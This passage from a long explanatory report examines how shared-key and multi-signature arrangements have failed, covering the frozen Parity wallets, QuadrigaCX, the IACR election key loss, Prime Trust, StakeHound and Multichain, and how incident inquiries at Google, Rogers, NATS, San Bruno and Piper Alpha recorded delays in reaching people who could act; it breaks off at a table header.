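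Ethereum had altered its ledger to recover funds once before, after a hacker drained 3.6 million ether from an investment fund called The DAO in 2016. *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017) documents the "irregular state change" that moved ether out of a list of accounts and into one from which investors could withdraw it. Opponents of the change kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic. Both sides of the Parity dispute have cited that fork ever since, one as a precedent and the other as a warning.

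The first candidate for a rescue was Ethereum Improvement Proposal 156 (EIP-156), which Ethereum's founder Vitalik Buterin had made in October 2016 for returning ether from stuck accounts. As CoinDesk (2017) explained, it covered only contracts that were empty or had no code, and the Parity wallets still had code. In December 2017 Parity published its own plan, admitting that it was a "rescue operation" and would need a hard fork. The reception was hostile, and Finance Magnates ran the headline *Parity Back to Drawing Board as Community Rejects Rescue Plan*. The developer Afri Schoedon, posting as 5chdn (2017), then took over Buterin's proposal in *EIP-156* and added a part written for the Parity library.

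The narrowest proposal, made in April 2018, was *Restore Contract Code at 0x863DF6BFa4469f3ead0bE8f9F2AAE51c91A907b4* (Schoedon, 2018), better known as EIP-999. It would have restored that one library in a patched version that nobody could claim or destroy, without moving any ether or changing the total supply. Nick Johnson, an Ethereum core developer, told CoinDesk (2018) that he favoured recovery when it costs little relative to the sum, the owner is clear and the funds are definitively locked. He thought the Parity case met all three conditions. 3esmit, who in August 2017 had recommended initialising the library, also welcomed the proposal.

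Most of the objections concerned the consequences of a rescue. In the discussion thread for *EIP-999*, one participant warned that people with large sums at stake would have reason to bribe anyone who could choose whose mistakes to reverse. Others asked why Parity's users should come before the many people who had lost smaller amounts to other bugs. Some held that Ethereum's value depends on nobody being able to change the ledger, and that a rescue would reward a company for deploying code without a proper audit. Another objection was that the wallets had worked as designed, with a permanent reference to a library that someone then deleted.

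Some of these objections conflicted. Another proposal, EIP-867, would have set a common standard for recovery requests. Schoedon observed that people rejected EIP-867 because they thought recoveries should be rare exceptions, and then rejected EIP-999 because it was an exception. The worry about bribery applies to both proposals, since both require people to judge which cases deserve help. The complaint that EIP-999 would have interfered with property is weaker. Unlike the DAO fork, which took ether out of accounts, restoring the library would only have let owners use ether already in their own accounts.

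Ether holders voted against EIP-999 in an informal, non-binding coin vote that Schoedon did not endorse. An editor of the proposals had explained that developers would decide whether to include the change in a fork, and users would ultimately decide whether to run it. Parity's founders said they had "no intention to split the Ethereum chain", CoinGeek reported. According to CoinDesk (2018), Schoedon tried in July 2018 to have the proposal marked as accepted on the grounds that nobody had raised technical objections, and opponents responded by asking for it to be marked as rejected. Parity's Jutta Steiner was still arguing for a further hard fork when she spoke to Fortune (2019).

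The ether was still frozen in 2026. It was worth roughly $811 million at the early December price of about $1,579 per ether listed in CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). Ethereum's developers have disabled the kind of self-destruction that deleted the library, but the change is not retroactive.

Owners have continued to look for ways to recover their funds. The recovery proposal of November 2025 would give them tokens that they could gradually exchange for ether, paid for from transaction fees that the network currently destroys. According to the proposal, this would not require a hard fork, but that is doubtful because the network's rules require those fees to be destroyed. In a later discussion, a participant conceded that the proposal seemed to have no community support.

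By May 2026 supporters of the owners had published *EIP-XXXX*, which would restore any shared library that an unauthorised person had destroyed, provided it met six conditions. They want a decision before planned changes to Ethereum's storage make the repair harder and perhaps allow the network to discard dormant wallets altogether. One reply suggested trying to create a new contract that happens to get the dead library's address. That would mean searching about 2¹⁶⁰ possibilities. A million graphics processors, each testing a billion a second, would need around 5 × 10²⁵ years. (The proposal's supporters put it at 10²⁷, which is too high but leads to the same conclusion.)

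*EIP-XXXX* also has its own quorum rule. Owners of at least half the frozen ether must consent to the repair, and owners of 10% or more can block it by objecting. Polkadot holds about 60% of the frozen ether, so it could meet the consent requirement alone. A single verified owner can consent for a whole wallet. ICONOMI, with 22%, could block the repair alone, but only if enough of its keyholders signed to meet the wallet's usual threshold.

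If few owners respond, an alternative route requires replies covering only 30% of the ether, with 83% of that in favour. The response threshold is this low because the proposal's supporters expect that many owners have by now lost their keys or become unreachable. If they are right, restoring the library would no longer free all the ether. Some groups that could easily have reached a quorum in November 2017 would get their wallet back but no longer have enough keys to open it.

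## QuadrigaCX and other cases of lost or single-held keys

None of the Parity owners had lost a key when their wallets froze. The best-known lost-key story began a year later at QuadrigaCX, a Canadian cryptocurrency exchange, but a lost key explains very little of the money that went missing there. Four later cases do involve a real loss of access, and in three of them the group had fewer independent keyholders than its rules suggested.

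### The story in early 2019

On 14 January 2019 QuadrigaCX announced that its chief executive, Gerald Cotten, had died the previous month on his honeymoon in India. The exchange soon went offline and filed for creditor protection. According to Banking Dive, the exchange said that only Cotten had known the private keys to its "cold wallets", whose keys are kept offline to protect them from hackers. He had also run the business from an encrypted laptop, and the people he left behind did not have the password.

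Quadriga had been the largest exchange in Canada, and it owed more than 76,000 clients a combined C$215 million. According to CTV News, most people thought the money was lost because only Cotten had the password. On that account, the coins still existed, but they were held under a 1-of-1 rule and the only keyholder was gone.

Some clients were suspicious because the exchange had accepted deposits for more than a month between Cotten's death and the announcement, while failing to pay some withdrawals. Their lawyers asked the police to exhume the body and prove that he was dead, but the real problem was that the wallets held no money.

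### Where the money went

Investigators at the Ontario Securities Commission rejected lost keys as the explanation for clients' losses in *QuadrigaCX* (2020). They spent about ten months reviewing blockchain data, witness interviews and the exchange's records of more than six million transactions. The bankruptcy trustee, Ernst & Young, had recovered or identified C$46 million, leaving clients C$169 million short. The investigators divided the shortfall as follows.

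| Cause | C$ million |
| --- | --- |
| Cotten's trading against his own clients | 115 |
| Cotten's trading with client money on three other exchanges | 28 |
| Cotten's living and travel expenses | 2 |
| Estimated operating loss | 1 |
| Not established | 23 |

Cotten traded against his clients by opening accounts on his own exchange under invented names, chiefly "Chris Markay", and crediting them with fake balances. In the investigators' simplified example, a client sells 10 ether to Chris Markay at $100 each. The client's account now shows $1,000, but no real dollars have arrived. If the price drops to $80 before the client withdraws, Cotten can raise only $800 by selling the ether, so he takes the other $200 from a second client's deposit, while that client's account still shows the full balance.

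Cotten made more than 250,000 trades through the Markay account and once credited it with a fictitious $100 million. He also sold bitcoin that the exchange did not have, so the exchange lost money whenever the price rose. In 2017 the price rose from about C$1,300 to C$18,000. The investigators concluded that by November 2016, two years before his death, the fake balances had made insolvency all but certain. When he died, Quadriga had almost no assets left.

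The exchange had lost access to some of its money before Cotten died. In June 2017 a coding error trapped more than 67,000 ether, worth about C$10 million when the investigators wrote their report. In January 2018 a bank froze C$26 million held by one of Quadriga's payment processors, and released it only after Cotten's death. That C$26 million, which Cotten had been unable to reach, made up more than half of what the trustee recovered for clients.

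The regulator's staff did not examine Cotten's encrypted devices, and three other exchanges did not provide the records the staff sought. The staff thought further trading losses and fees probably explained much of the C$23 million they could not trace. Even if all of it sat in wallets that nobody could open, lost keys would account for only 14% of the shortfall.

The report also warns that no tribunal or court has tested its findings. The regulator brought no case because Cotten was dead and the company bankrupt. The lack of testing matters most for the finding of fraud, which depends partly on intent and which Cotten could not answer. The finding that little money remained is based on transaction records and what the trustee could find.

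### What sole control explains

In 2018 Cotten claimed in an email that clients' cryptocurrency was in "secure and offline multi-signature wallets". The investigators found that this was untrue. Quadriga kept most of its coins in wallets connected to the internet or in accounts at other exchanges. Cotten once told a contractor that an address was cold storage, when it was the deposit address for his own account elsewhere.

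Cotten's co-founder, chief financial officer, lawyers and accountants all left in 2016, after he abandoned a plan to list the company on a stock exchange. From then on he alone controlled the assets, and one contractor said that "everything had to go through him."

A real multisig with an independent second signer would have made part of the fraud harder. Cotten would have needed that person's approval each time he moved coins to his accounts on other exchanges, where he lost C$28 million. The larger loss began with false entries in Quadriga's internal ledger, which no signature protected. The money then left as ordinary withdrawals by real clients, which a second signer would have had no obvious reason to refuse. Catching the false entries required comparing what the exchange owed with what it held, and Quadriga had kept no proper accounts since 2016.

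Sole control also made the lost-key story believable. Clients couldn't tell whether Quadriga had lost access to their money or no longer had it, because the exchange had never let them check what it held. A second keyholder could have opened the wallets in January 2019 and seen that they were nearly empty.

### The cryptographers' election

The loss of a key in the 2025 election at the IACR, the cryptographers' association, is not in dispute. Members voted from 17 October to 16 November to fill three director and four officer posts and to decide on changes to the bylaws. The IACR (2025) had named Francisco Rodríguez-Henríquez, Moti Yung and Dario Fiore as the election committee in its August board minutes. They were the trustees for the Helios voting system. After the vote closed, the other two uploaded their parts of the decryption, but Yung had lost his key.

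Anyone could see on the public election page which trustee's part was missing. The rerun opened on 21 November with the same candidates and voter list. Turner reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that Yung resigned as trustee and that Michel Abdalla, then the association's president, replaced him. The association also promised clearer written procedures for trustees. The new vote was due to close on 20 December, 34 days after the first. Because the members could vote again, the permanent loss delayed the election by only about a month.

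The reasons for requiring all three trustees go back to the association's first trial of Helios. In *The Helios e-Voting Demo for the IACR*, Haber, Benaloh and Halevi (2010) judged that outsiders were unlikely to put much effort into attacking such an election. Insiders had more at stake in the result, and some ran the association's server while standing for office. The organisers therefore used an outside server. They also copied the roles of the old paper elections, in which a committee oversaw the count, and made every committee member a trustee.

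Helios then turned "every member is a trustee" into "every trustee must take part". Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, in *REACTIVE*, describe how it makes a shared key. Each trustee i picks a secret number $s_i$ and publishes $g^{s_i}$, where g is a fixed public number and the arithmetic makes it infeasible to work back to $s_i$. Multiplying the published values gives the key that encrypts the votes:

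$$K = g^{s_1} \cdot g^{s_2} \cdot g^{s_3} = g^{\,s_1+s_2+s_3}.$$

Decryption needs the sum of all three secrets, although no one has to add them up in one place. If one secret is missing, the sum could be anything, whereas in Shamir's scheme any k points are enough to recover the curve. Benaloh and his co-authors call the three-secret method "even more fragile than the single-key protocol" because losing any one of the secrets prevents the count.

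The software may have mattered as much as the fear of collusion. In *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), a Security Cryptography Whatever podcast episode with a voting systems specialist, the speakers note that Helios has no k-of-n option itself, although other developers have published versions that do. A proper k-of-n key also takes more work to set up. According to Benaloh and colleagues, the trustees must exchange secret messages over several rounds, using code that even an expert may be uncomfortable reviewing on the spot.

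Three trustees could use the same software to get a 2-of-3 rule, like the one adopted for the rerun, more simply if each gave a copy of their key to the next trustee in a circle. Each trustee would then hold two of the three keys, and any two trustees would together hold all three. If each trustee has a 1% chance of losing everything they hold during an election, this reduces the chance of a failed count from about 3% to 0.03%.

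The drawback of a 2-of-3 threshold is that two trustees could collude to read how members voted or learn the result early. They could hardly announce a false result unnoticed, though, because anyone can verify a Helios tally.

A commenter on Schneier on Security suggested 3-of-5 instead. That would have kept the protection against two colluding trustees and allowed for two lost keys, but the association would have had to find two more trustees who were unlikely to collude with the others. In 2025 all three trustees were on the association's board, two as directors and one as a conference chair. That made them less independent than three strangers would have been, though nothing suggests that any of them considered colluding.

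### Prime Trust and the steel plates

The association learned of Yung's loss within days because it needed his key as soon as the vote closed. Prime Trust, a Nevada company that held cryptocurrency and cash for customers, went years without opening one of its wallets.

Prime Trust set up the wallet, called "98f" in court papers, in March 2018. According to Crypto News Australia's *Prime Trust Filing Reveals Cascade of Failures That Led To Bankruptcy Filing*, opening it required several signatures and physical devices. The devices were steel plates, which 404 Media reports were laser-etched with Prime Trust's seed phrases, the lists of words from which a wallet's private keys can be regenerated. Steel plates survive fires that would destroy paper, but they can be misplaced just as easily.

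In 2019 Prime Trust moved its holdings to a platform run by Fireblocks, a company that sells secure storage for digital assets. But Prime Trust kept giving customers deposit addresses for its old wallet, 98f, and money continued to arrive there because deposits need no signature. In December 2021 a customer asked to withdraw more ether than the company could supply from its other wallets. Employees tried to draw on 98f and discovered that they did not have the plates. 404 Media puts the contents of the wallet at $38.9 million.

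The wallet's weakness was that nobody had checked whether the signers could still sign. A test withdrawal of a few dollars in 2019 would have revealed either that the plates were missing or, if they weren't, that the wallet was still in use. Blockworks' *Prime Core fell victim to mismanagement, felt ‘ripple effect’ from crypto winter* calls multiple signers' access to the wallet an evident security shortfall. That seems wrong, because requiring several signatures guards against theft, and nobody stole from this wallet.

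Employees then began using cash from clients' accounts to buy cryptocurrency, according to the bankruptcy filing. Because they could not reach the right money, they spent money they had no right to use. A liveness failure had caused a safety failure, the reverse of what happened at Parity.

In June 2023 Nevada's regulator asked a court to appoint a receiver. According to the petition quoted by Fortune (2023), Prime Trust owed clients $69.5 million in digital assets and had $68.65 million. That gap is small, but it does not include any cash that employees had already spent replacing the missing coins. When the company filed for bankruptcy, it still could not access the 98f wallet.

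### StakeHound and Fireblocks

StakeHound, a Swiss company, staked customers' ether, locking it up with the Ethereum network to earn rewards, and gave them a token they could trade in the meantime. The key for withdrawing the staked ether was split into four shares, and any three were enough to use it. In June 2021 StakeHound sued Fireblocks in the Tel Aviv District Court, alleging that Fireblocks had lost two of the shares. Orbach (2021), in *Cryptocurrency security company Fireblocks sued for losing $75 million worth of ETH*, reports a claim of 245.5 million shekels.

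StakeHound alleged, as quoted by Aguilar in *StakeHound Sues Fireblocks Over ETH 38K Staking Wound*, that Fireblocks had not generated its keys in a production environment, had lost both of them, and had left the keys needed to decrypt its two shares out of the backup. A third company, Coincover, held the backup. According to ForkLog's *Lawsuit filed against Fireblocks over alleged loss of 38,178 ETH*, StakeHound said in its complaint that Coincover received the wrong data and could not check it at first because of a confidentiality agreement. A backup is worth little if its holder is not allowed to test it, because errors may be discovered only after the original is lost.

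Fireblocks denied wrongdoing and said, in a response quoted in Fernau's *Stakehound Accuses Fireblocks of Losing $74M of ETH*, that the shares for this project "were managed outside of the Fireblocks platform". StakeHound complained that the keys did not come from a production environment, so both companies describe a special arrangement outside the normal system. They disagree about who was responsible for it. An observer interviewed in CTech's *Loss of $75 million in Ether highlights infancy of crypto infrastructure* called it a side project and said it was unclear who was supposed to store the shares or back them up.

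Whoever was at fault, the way the shares were distributed weakened the 3-of-4 threshold, which should allow for the loss of any one keyholder. If Fireblocks held two of the four shares, as StakeHound alleged, no withdrawal was possible without it, because everyone else together held only two. One mishap at the company could therefore make the ether permanently inaccessible. A thief would also have needed to break into only two places to collect three shares.

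StakeHound discovered the problem before it needed the key. Ethereum did not allow withdrawals of staked ether until April 2023, so in June 2021 the company could only say that its 38,178 ether "may have been rendered inaccessible". The early discovery gave it some time to look for another copy of the key. The owner of a stop key used only in an emergency would not have that time unless somebody checked the key beforehand.

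### Multichain's servers

Multichain was a service that moved cryptocurrency between blockchains. It signed transfers by multi-party computation, with a key share on each of several computers called nodes. Different operators ran the nodes, so in principle no one person could move the funds.

On 21 May 2023 Chinese police took Multichain's chief executive, known as Zhaojun, from his home. The team contacted the node operators and learned that they could no longer log in. Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023) quotes the team as saying that all the servers "were actually running under Zhaojun's personal cloud server account". Nobody else on the team had access to it. The Block reports that the police had also taken his computers, phones, hardware wallets and recovery phrases.

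Meanwhile, a fault in a network update had left users' transfers stuck, and the team could not fix it. On 4 June, two weeks after the arrest, Zhaojun's family let the developers use his home computer, according to the timeline published by ForkLog. A relative had a key to the house, and credentials stored on the computer gave the team part of its access back. The operators' key shares played no part in this.

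The same concentration of access left the funds exposed. On 6 and 7 July an unknown party moved about $130 million out of Multichain. A few days later Zhaojun's sister transferred more, which the team described as an attempt to preserve the remaining assets. The police detained her too, and Multichain then shut down. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China* puts her transfer at about $107 million, while Crowdfund Insider's headline gives $220 million as the amount she might be holding.

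Most of this account comes from the team's statement in July. The team had a motive to blame a man who could not reply, and its statement does not establish who took the $130 million. Its central admission, that one person's account could switch everyone else off, is more believable because it was embarrassing to make after presenting Multichain as a system under shared control.

### How many independent keyholders a group really has

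Two numbers measure how far a group's control is really shared. The first is the smallest number of separate mishaps that would block an authorised action. The second is the smallest number of separate people or places a wrongdoer would have to win over or break into to force an unauthorised one. For a k-of-n rule with fully independent keyholders, these are n − k + 1 and k.

Under a real 3-of-4 rule, losing two keyholders blocks action, and any three can act. If StakeHound's allegation is right, one company held two of the four shares, so losing that company alone would block action, and the company needed only one other keyholder to act. The IACR's rule required all three keyholders by design, so losing any one of them blocked action. At Multichain, one party could block action or act alone, however many operators ran nodes, because every operator depended on the same cloud account. Five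 people who authorise emergency stops through one company login would be in the same position.

Shared software can have a similar effect. Benaloh and colleagues observe that election trustees typically use identical software from a single supplier, and that many of them "just push the buttons they are told to". If that software were corrupt, it could leak every trustee's key while showing each trustee exactly what they expected. Ideally, each trustee would bring their own device and write their own software, but Benaloh and colleagues know of no current election that works this way and do not expect it to become common. A group can more easily check whether its keyholders share an account, a building, a backup or an administrator.

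| Case | Nominal rule | Independent holders in practice | Cause of the failure | Did access return? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QuadrigaCX | Multisig, according to Cotten | 1 | Mostly fraud, before Cotten's death | Little was left to reach; C$46 million recovered or identified |
| IACR election | 3-of-3 | 3, all on one board | One lost key | No; members voted again |
| Prime Trust | Several signatures and physical devices | 0 by December 2021 | Missing steel plates and an unfinished migration | No, as of the bankruptcy filing |
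| StakeHound | 3-of-4 | At most 3, one with a veto | Two lost shares, according to StakeHound | Not by the time of the lawsuit |
| Multichain | Several node operators | 1 | Police detained the account holder | In part, after two weeks |

These cases became public because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often such failures happen. Public reports can also be wrong about the cause. In February 2019, for example, QuadrigaCX would have been at or near the top of any list of lost-key cases.

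The IACR's elections provide the closest thing to a rate of key loss. The previous year's election went normally, with 932 votes, although one committee member thought the process still involved too much manual work (IACR, 2024). If the association has held one Helios election a year since the 2010 trial, always with three trustees, it has relied on roughly 45 keys. Under a rule that requires every key, losing any one of them would have stopped a count. One loss in 45 is about 2%, but with only one event, the true rate could plausibly be below 0.1% or above 10%. These keyholders were also cryptographers who knew when they would need their keys, and keyholders in an emergency have less warning.

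## What outage and accident inquiries found about people who could not be reached

Inquiries into outages and accidents sometimes record, almost minute by minute, how long responders took to reach the people they needed. The five cases here are a Google password system in 2012, the Rogers telephone network in Canada in 2022, British air traffic control in 2023, a gas pipeline in San Bruno, California, in 2010 and the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. In each case, an urgent action had to wait for a particular person, object or decision, much as a stop order waits for its third signature, although none of the delays came from a k-of-n signing rule.

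San Bruno and Piper Alpha are the closest parallels to an emergency stop, because people there had to stop a flow of fuel. In the Google, Rogers and air traffic control cases, the urgent action was a repair or a restart.

### The combination inside the broken system

Google employees stored shared passwords in an internal password manager. On 27 September 2012, the company's transport team emailed thousands of them that the WiFi password on the commuter buses had changed. So many people looked up the new password that the password manager stopped responding. Its traffic moved to a backup copy, which promptly failed too. *The Intersection of Security and Reliability*, a chapter in an O'Reilly book by Google engineers, describes the recovery.

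The engineer on call was in New York and had never dealt with a failure of this service, which had run for five years without one. Restarting it required a smart card, and the cards were in safes in several Google offices, but not in New York. The engineer asked a colleague in Australia to fetch one, but the colleague couldn't open the safe because its combination was stored in the password manager.

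The dependence was circular, because the restart needed a card, the card was in a safe, and the safe's combination was stored in the system that needed the restart. Waiting is enough when a keyholder is asleep, but it cannot resolve a loop like this, so someone has to break it from outside. A colleague in California had memorised the combination of the safe there and took out a card. The service still failed to start, with the error "could not load any of the cards protecting this key".

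The engineers in Australia then used a power drill to open their safe, which took an hour. Their cards produced the same error. After another hour, the team realised that the green light on the card reader did not mean the card was inserted correctly. They turned the card over and the service restarted.

The recovery therefore took more than two hours, and the hour of drilling probably gained nothing, since the Californian card seems to have worked all along. There were several cards in several countries, and apparently any one of them was enough, which is closer to a 1-of-n rule than to 3-of-5. The quorum formula would have put the chance of success near 100%. But the engineers in both countries misread the card reader in the same way, and at least one safe depended on the failed service for its combination, problems that another safe in another office would not have fixed.

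Keeping a safe's combination in a password manager is a reasonable precaution against theft. A copy kept elsewhere lets people open the safe when the password manager is down, but gives a thief another place to find the combination. In *Design for Recovery*, another chapter by Google engineers, Joyner, McCune and colleagues accept that risk for emergency logins, which they say can't rely on the usual login service. They also warn that short-lived credentials, though safer if stolen, become a "time bomb" if an outage outlasts them. They recommend making emergency credentials last longer than any outage the organisation expects, despite the added security risk.

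### A network failure that cut off its own repair crew

At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July 2022, staff at Rogers deleted a filter from some of the company's routers, the machines that direct network traffic. A flood of routing data then crashed the routers at the core of the network. More than 12 million customers lost their telephone or internet service, and Rogers finished restoring it at about 7 a.m. the next day. Canada's telecoms regulator commissioned an independent review, Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024).

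Engineers normally log in to distant routers through a management network. At Rogers that network ran over the same core that had crashed, so engineers working remotely could not get in. The operations centre had no backup line from another company. Rogers also had a plan for calling staff to agreed assembly points in a crisis, but most staff relied on Rogers for their phones and internet.

Rogers staff reached the operations centre two hours and seven minutes after the outage began. Nearly five hours in, the company was sending other companies' SIM cards to its sites so that people there could talk to each other. Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause.

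It is hard to say how many of those 14 hours were due to the broken communications. The engineers could not at first see the routers' error logs because they had lost access. But Rogers had also made several changes to the network that night, and the technicians first focused on the core routers, although the fault was in the routers flooding them. Even with working phones, they would still have had to work out which change was to blame. The public version of the review also blacks out much of the restoration timeline. According to the CRTC's *Telecom* staff letter, publishing such details could help attackers and harm Rogers's competitive position.

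The case shows how a group could overestimate its chance of a quorum. Suppose five keyholders each answer 95% of test calls, and any three must approve a stop. If they answer independently, the chance of a quorum is 99.9%. But if four of them use the same mobile network and the emergency takes it down, only one can answer and the chance is zero. The test calls accurately measured how often people answer on an ordinary day, but a stop order depends on how likely they are to answer during the emergency.

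Rogers has since built a separate management network and installed backup lines from other companies at the operations centre and other critical sites. Everyone on its incident and crisis teams now has a backup means of communication from another provider. Rogers also decided to give its wireless and wireline networks separate cores, so that one fault would be less likely to disable both. That work was unfinished at the time of the review.

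Routers can also be set to return to their previous configuration if the engineer making a change loses contact before confirming it, which undoes the change without any phone calls. A system that stops unless someone renews its permission to run works on the same principle. Rogers had not switched on this router setting, and Xona Partners were unsure whether it would have helped on the routers where the fault began.

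### The journey to the machine

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the software that processes flight plans for British air traffic control received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route involved two places with the code DVL, Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France. The software confused them and calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace before entering it, so it treated the data as corrupt and shut down. The backup ran identical software and also shut down when it processed the plan, and the whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

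Staff could still enter flight plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, compared with the usual 700 to 800 at busy times. The disruption affected more than 700,000 people. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the industry regulator, appointed an independent panel to investigate. The timeline in the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) makes it possible to divide the outage into stages.

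| Stage | Local time | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure until first contact with the on-call specialist | 08:32–09:06 | 34 |
| Attempts to fix the system remotely | 09:06–10:12 | 66 |
| Decision to travel until arrival on site | 10:12–11:47 | 95 |
| On-site restarts, and calls to more senior experts | 11:47–12:39 | 52 |
| First call with the supplier until test plans went through | 12:39–13:26 | 47 |
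| Further work until automatic processing resumed | 13:26–14:27 | 61 |

The operator, NERL, had a generalist engineer on site at all times. Its system specialists worked on site on ordinary weekdays. On weekends and public holidays they were on call from home and were supposed to be within an hour of the site. The specialist that day had to travel to the site because the system could not be fully restarted remotely. The panel also found that the system's design made it hard to verify the specialist's login details.

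The restart that the specialist had come to perform did not work, so the journey may not explain most of the delay, even though it is the longest stage in the table. The faulty flight plan was still at the front of a queue, and the software read it and shut down again each time the connection came back. Engineers at the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, understood how the queue and the software interacted and told NERL to move that message out of the way. They estimated they found the solution within 30 minutes of being contacted.

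A specialist who lived next door would have saved time mainly by discovering sooner that a restart was useless. Calling the supplier earlier could have saved more. If NERL had called at 10:12, when it decided that the specialist should travel, and the remaining stages had taken as long as they did, automatic processing would have resumed at noon, almost two and a half hours earlier. This estimate is somewhat optimistic, because Frequentis Comsoft said NERL's work that morning had helped it rule out several causes quickly.

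The call came late because NERL worked up through its levels of expertise one at a time. At 10:58 its staff discussed whether they needed a design expert, the next level up, but they did not contact one until 11:53. The earlier time-to-quorum calculations were based on all keyholders being called at the same time. If a group calls them in order and waits on each one before trying the next, the waits add up, and the most useful person may be last on the list.

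NERL said that keeping specialists on site at all times would require another 102 staff and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. The panel put the total cost of the outage at £75 million to £100 million, so permanent cover would pay for itself only if it prevented an outage of this size every four to nine years. It would have shortened this outage but not prevented it. The panel did not think year-round cover was justified, but it asked NERL to match specialist cover to flight demand. The existing rota followed the maintenance schedule and left specialists at home on some of the busiest days of the year. NERL also added a filter to keep similar flight plans from reaching the software.

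People also had to reach equipment at San Bruno, where delay was much more dangerous. At 6:11 p.m. on 9 September 2010, a gas pipeline belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) burst in a residential area and the gas caught fire. Eight people died and 38 homes burned down. The fire station was about 300 yards away, and firefighters were at the scene within about two minutes. PG&E took 95 minutes to stop the gas, according to the NTSB's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board. (It is a coincidence that the British specialist's journey took the same time.)

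The line had no shutoff valves that worked automatically or that the control room could close remotely, so staff had to go out and close the valves on site. The control room's instruments were also slow to show where the break was. PG&E estimated that 47.6 million cubic feet of gas escaped, an average of half a million per minute of the delay.

Responders need to be able to do the job as well as arrive quickly. After a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in Rancho Cordova in 2008, the company first sent an unqualified person and lost time before a properly trained and equipped technician arrived. In San Francisco in 1981, the first people PG&E sent to a leak had neither the training nor the equipment to close the valves. An emergency plan that counts such people as available is less likely to work than it appears, as is one that counts a keyholder whose key is lost.

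The two 95-minute delays had very different consequences because the flight-planning software had already stopped itself, while the gas kept flowing until someone closed the valves. The specialist's absence prolonged the flight disruption, but the panel knew of no safety incident that resulted directly from the software failure.

On the afternoon before the pipeline burst, an electrical fault cut off the signal to a valve that regulated pressure, and the valve opened fully, as designed. A second valve limited the pressure to about 386 pounds per square inch, according to the CPUC, California's utilities regulator. That was too high for a badly welded section of pipe, but the second valve had worked without an electronic signal or a human decision.

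### Waiting for permission

At about 10 p.m. on 6 July 1988, an explosion on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform, started a fire that killed 167 men. The platform also gathered gas from two neighbouring platforms, Tartan and Claymore, as Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* explains. Lord Cullen's public inquiry criticised the managers of Tartan and Claymore, who kept their platforms producing after the explosion while they tried to contact Piper or sought instructions from their superiors on shore.

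British law already made each manager responsible for safety on his own platform, so the managers seem to have lacked confidence more than authority, though popular accounts often say they lacked permission to stop production. Their own platforms were not on fire, and they did not know how bad things were on Piper. A manager who halts production over what turns out to be a minor fire has to justify an expensive mistake. Asking a superior first shares the blame, but the decision then needs two people instead of one.

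The gas pipelines connected to Piper burst one after another. The first, from Tartan, failed about twenty minutes after the explosion, which left little time for telephone calls. The Loss Prevention Bulletin reports that the flames reached about 200 metres.

It is uncertain how much an earlier stop would have achieved. Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Process Safety Thirty Years After Piper Alpha Disaster* attributes the scale of the disaster mainly to the large amount of material already in the high-pressure pipelines connected to the platform. Halting production at the other end of the pipelines would have kept more from entering, but could not have removed what was already there. The managers' delay was a failure, but it should not be blamed for all the deaths that followed.

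The inquiry also lacked a complete record of who knew what. No senior member of Piper's own management survived, so the inquiry had to rely on other witnesses for its account of the decisions made there.

Unclear authority also slowed the response in less deadly cases. At NERL, several people managed the incident jointly, and the CAA panel listed the lack of a single accountable manager among the reasons the repair took so long. The NTSB found that PG&E had no command structure that put one person in charge, and recommended that it create one.

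At Rogers, the chief technology officer was able to contact his counterparts at two rival companies at 6:00 a.m., 77 minutes after the change that caused the outage. The company did not warn the operators of the emergency-call network until 8:39, more than two and a half hours later. Rogers explained that its operations centre had been cut off, but Xona Partners pointed out that someone else could have been assigned to send the warning.

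One person can run the response while several people are still required to approve an action, as long as the person in charge cannot sign for anyone else. A coordinator can call all five keyholders at once, track who has answered and give each of them the same facts. This would shorten the time to quorum without reducing the number of keys a thief needs. It would not help if the keyholders then called their own superiors for permission, as the managers near Piper did. If each keyholder under a 3-of-5 rule privately needs a manager's consent, six people have to agree.

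The Rogers outage also shows why organisations want second approvals. Rogers deleted the filter in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. It had originally rated the upgrade as high risk, but its method lowered the rating for later phases because the earlier ones had gone well. By the sixth phase the rating was low, so the change went ahead without laboratory tests or higher levels of approval. More scrutiny might have prevented the emergency. Joyner and colleagues report that a meaningful fraction of Google's outages between 2015 and 2018, though not most, came from one person acting without an engineering or procedural check.

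Stop orders often can't wait for a second approval the way planned changes can, so an organisation can require fewer signatures to stop a system than to start or alter it. This also makes false stops easier, so it suits systems that can restart with little disruption.

### Procedures that nobody had practised

The Google engineers lost an hour because a card was the wrong way up. Anyone who had restarted the service recently would probably have known what the green light meant, but the service had been reliable for five years, so nobody had needed to restart it. Keyholders for an emergency stop are likely to have the same problem, because the better the system behaves, the longer they go without using their keys.

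Emergency plans need to be practised. Rogers had a business continuity team that trained every year and a written process for incidents of this severity, but its staff still didn't have enough SIM cards from other networks. Xona Partners took the lack of backup access to the operations centre and remote sites as a sign that Rogers had not thoroughly practised and tested its disaster plan. A drill in which staff switched off their company phones would have revealed the problem within minutes. The NTSB asked PG&E to run periodic tests or drills to show that its new emergency procedure worked.

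Joyner and colleagues warn that special emergency tools can fail because the people using them are under stress and have rarely seen them. They prefer to make the emergency method as similar as possible to the everyday one. Google, for example, uses its ordinary software release system in emergencies too, but raises the limit on how fast releases can go out. For a stop order, this would mean that keyholders use their real keys for routine pauses, such as planned maintenance.

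Using keys routinely gives thieves more chances to steal them, and keyholders who approve a harmless pause every week may stop reading what they sign. A group could reduce the risk of theft by practising with a separate set of keys, but then it would not find out from the drill whether anyone had lost a real one.

### How the delays compare

| Case | Action that waited | Recorded delay | Main obstacles | What the organisation changed or the inquiry recommended |
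| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
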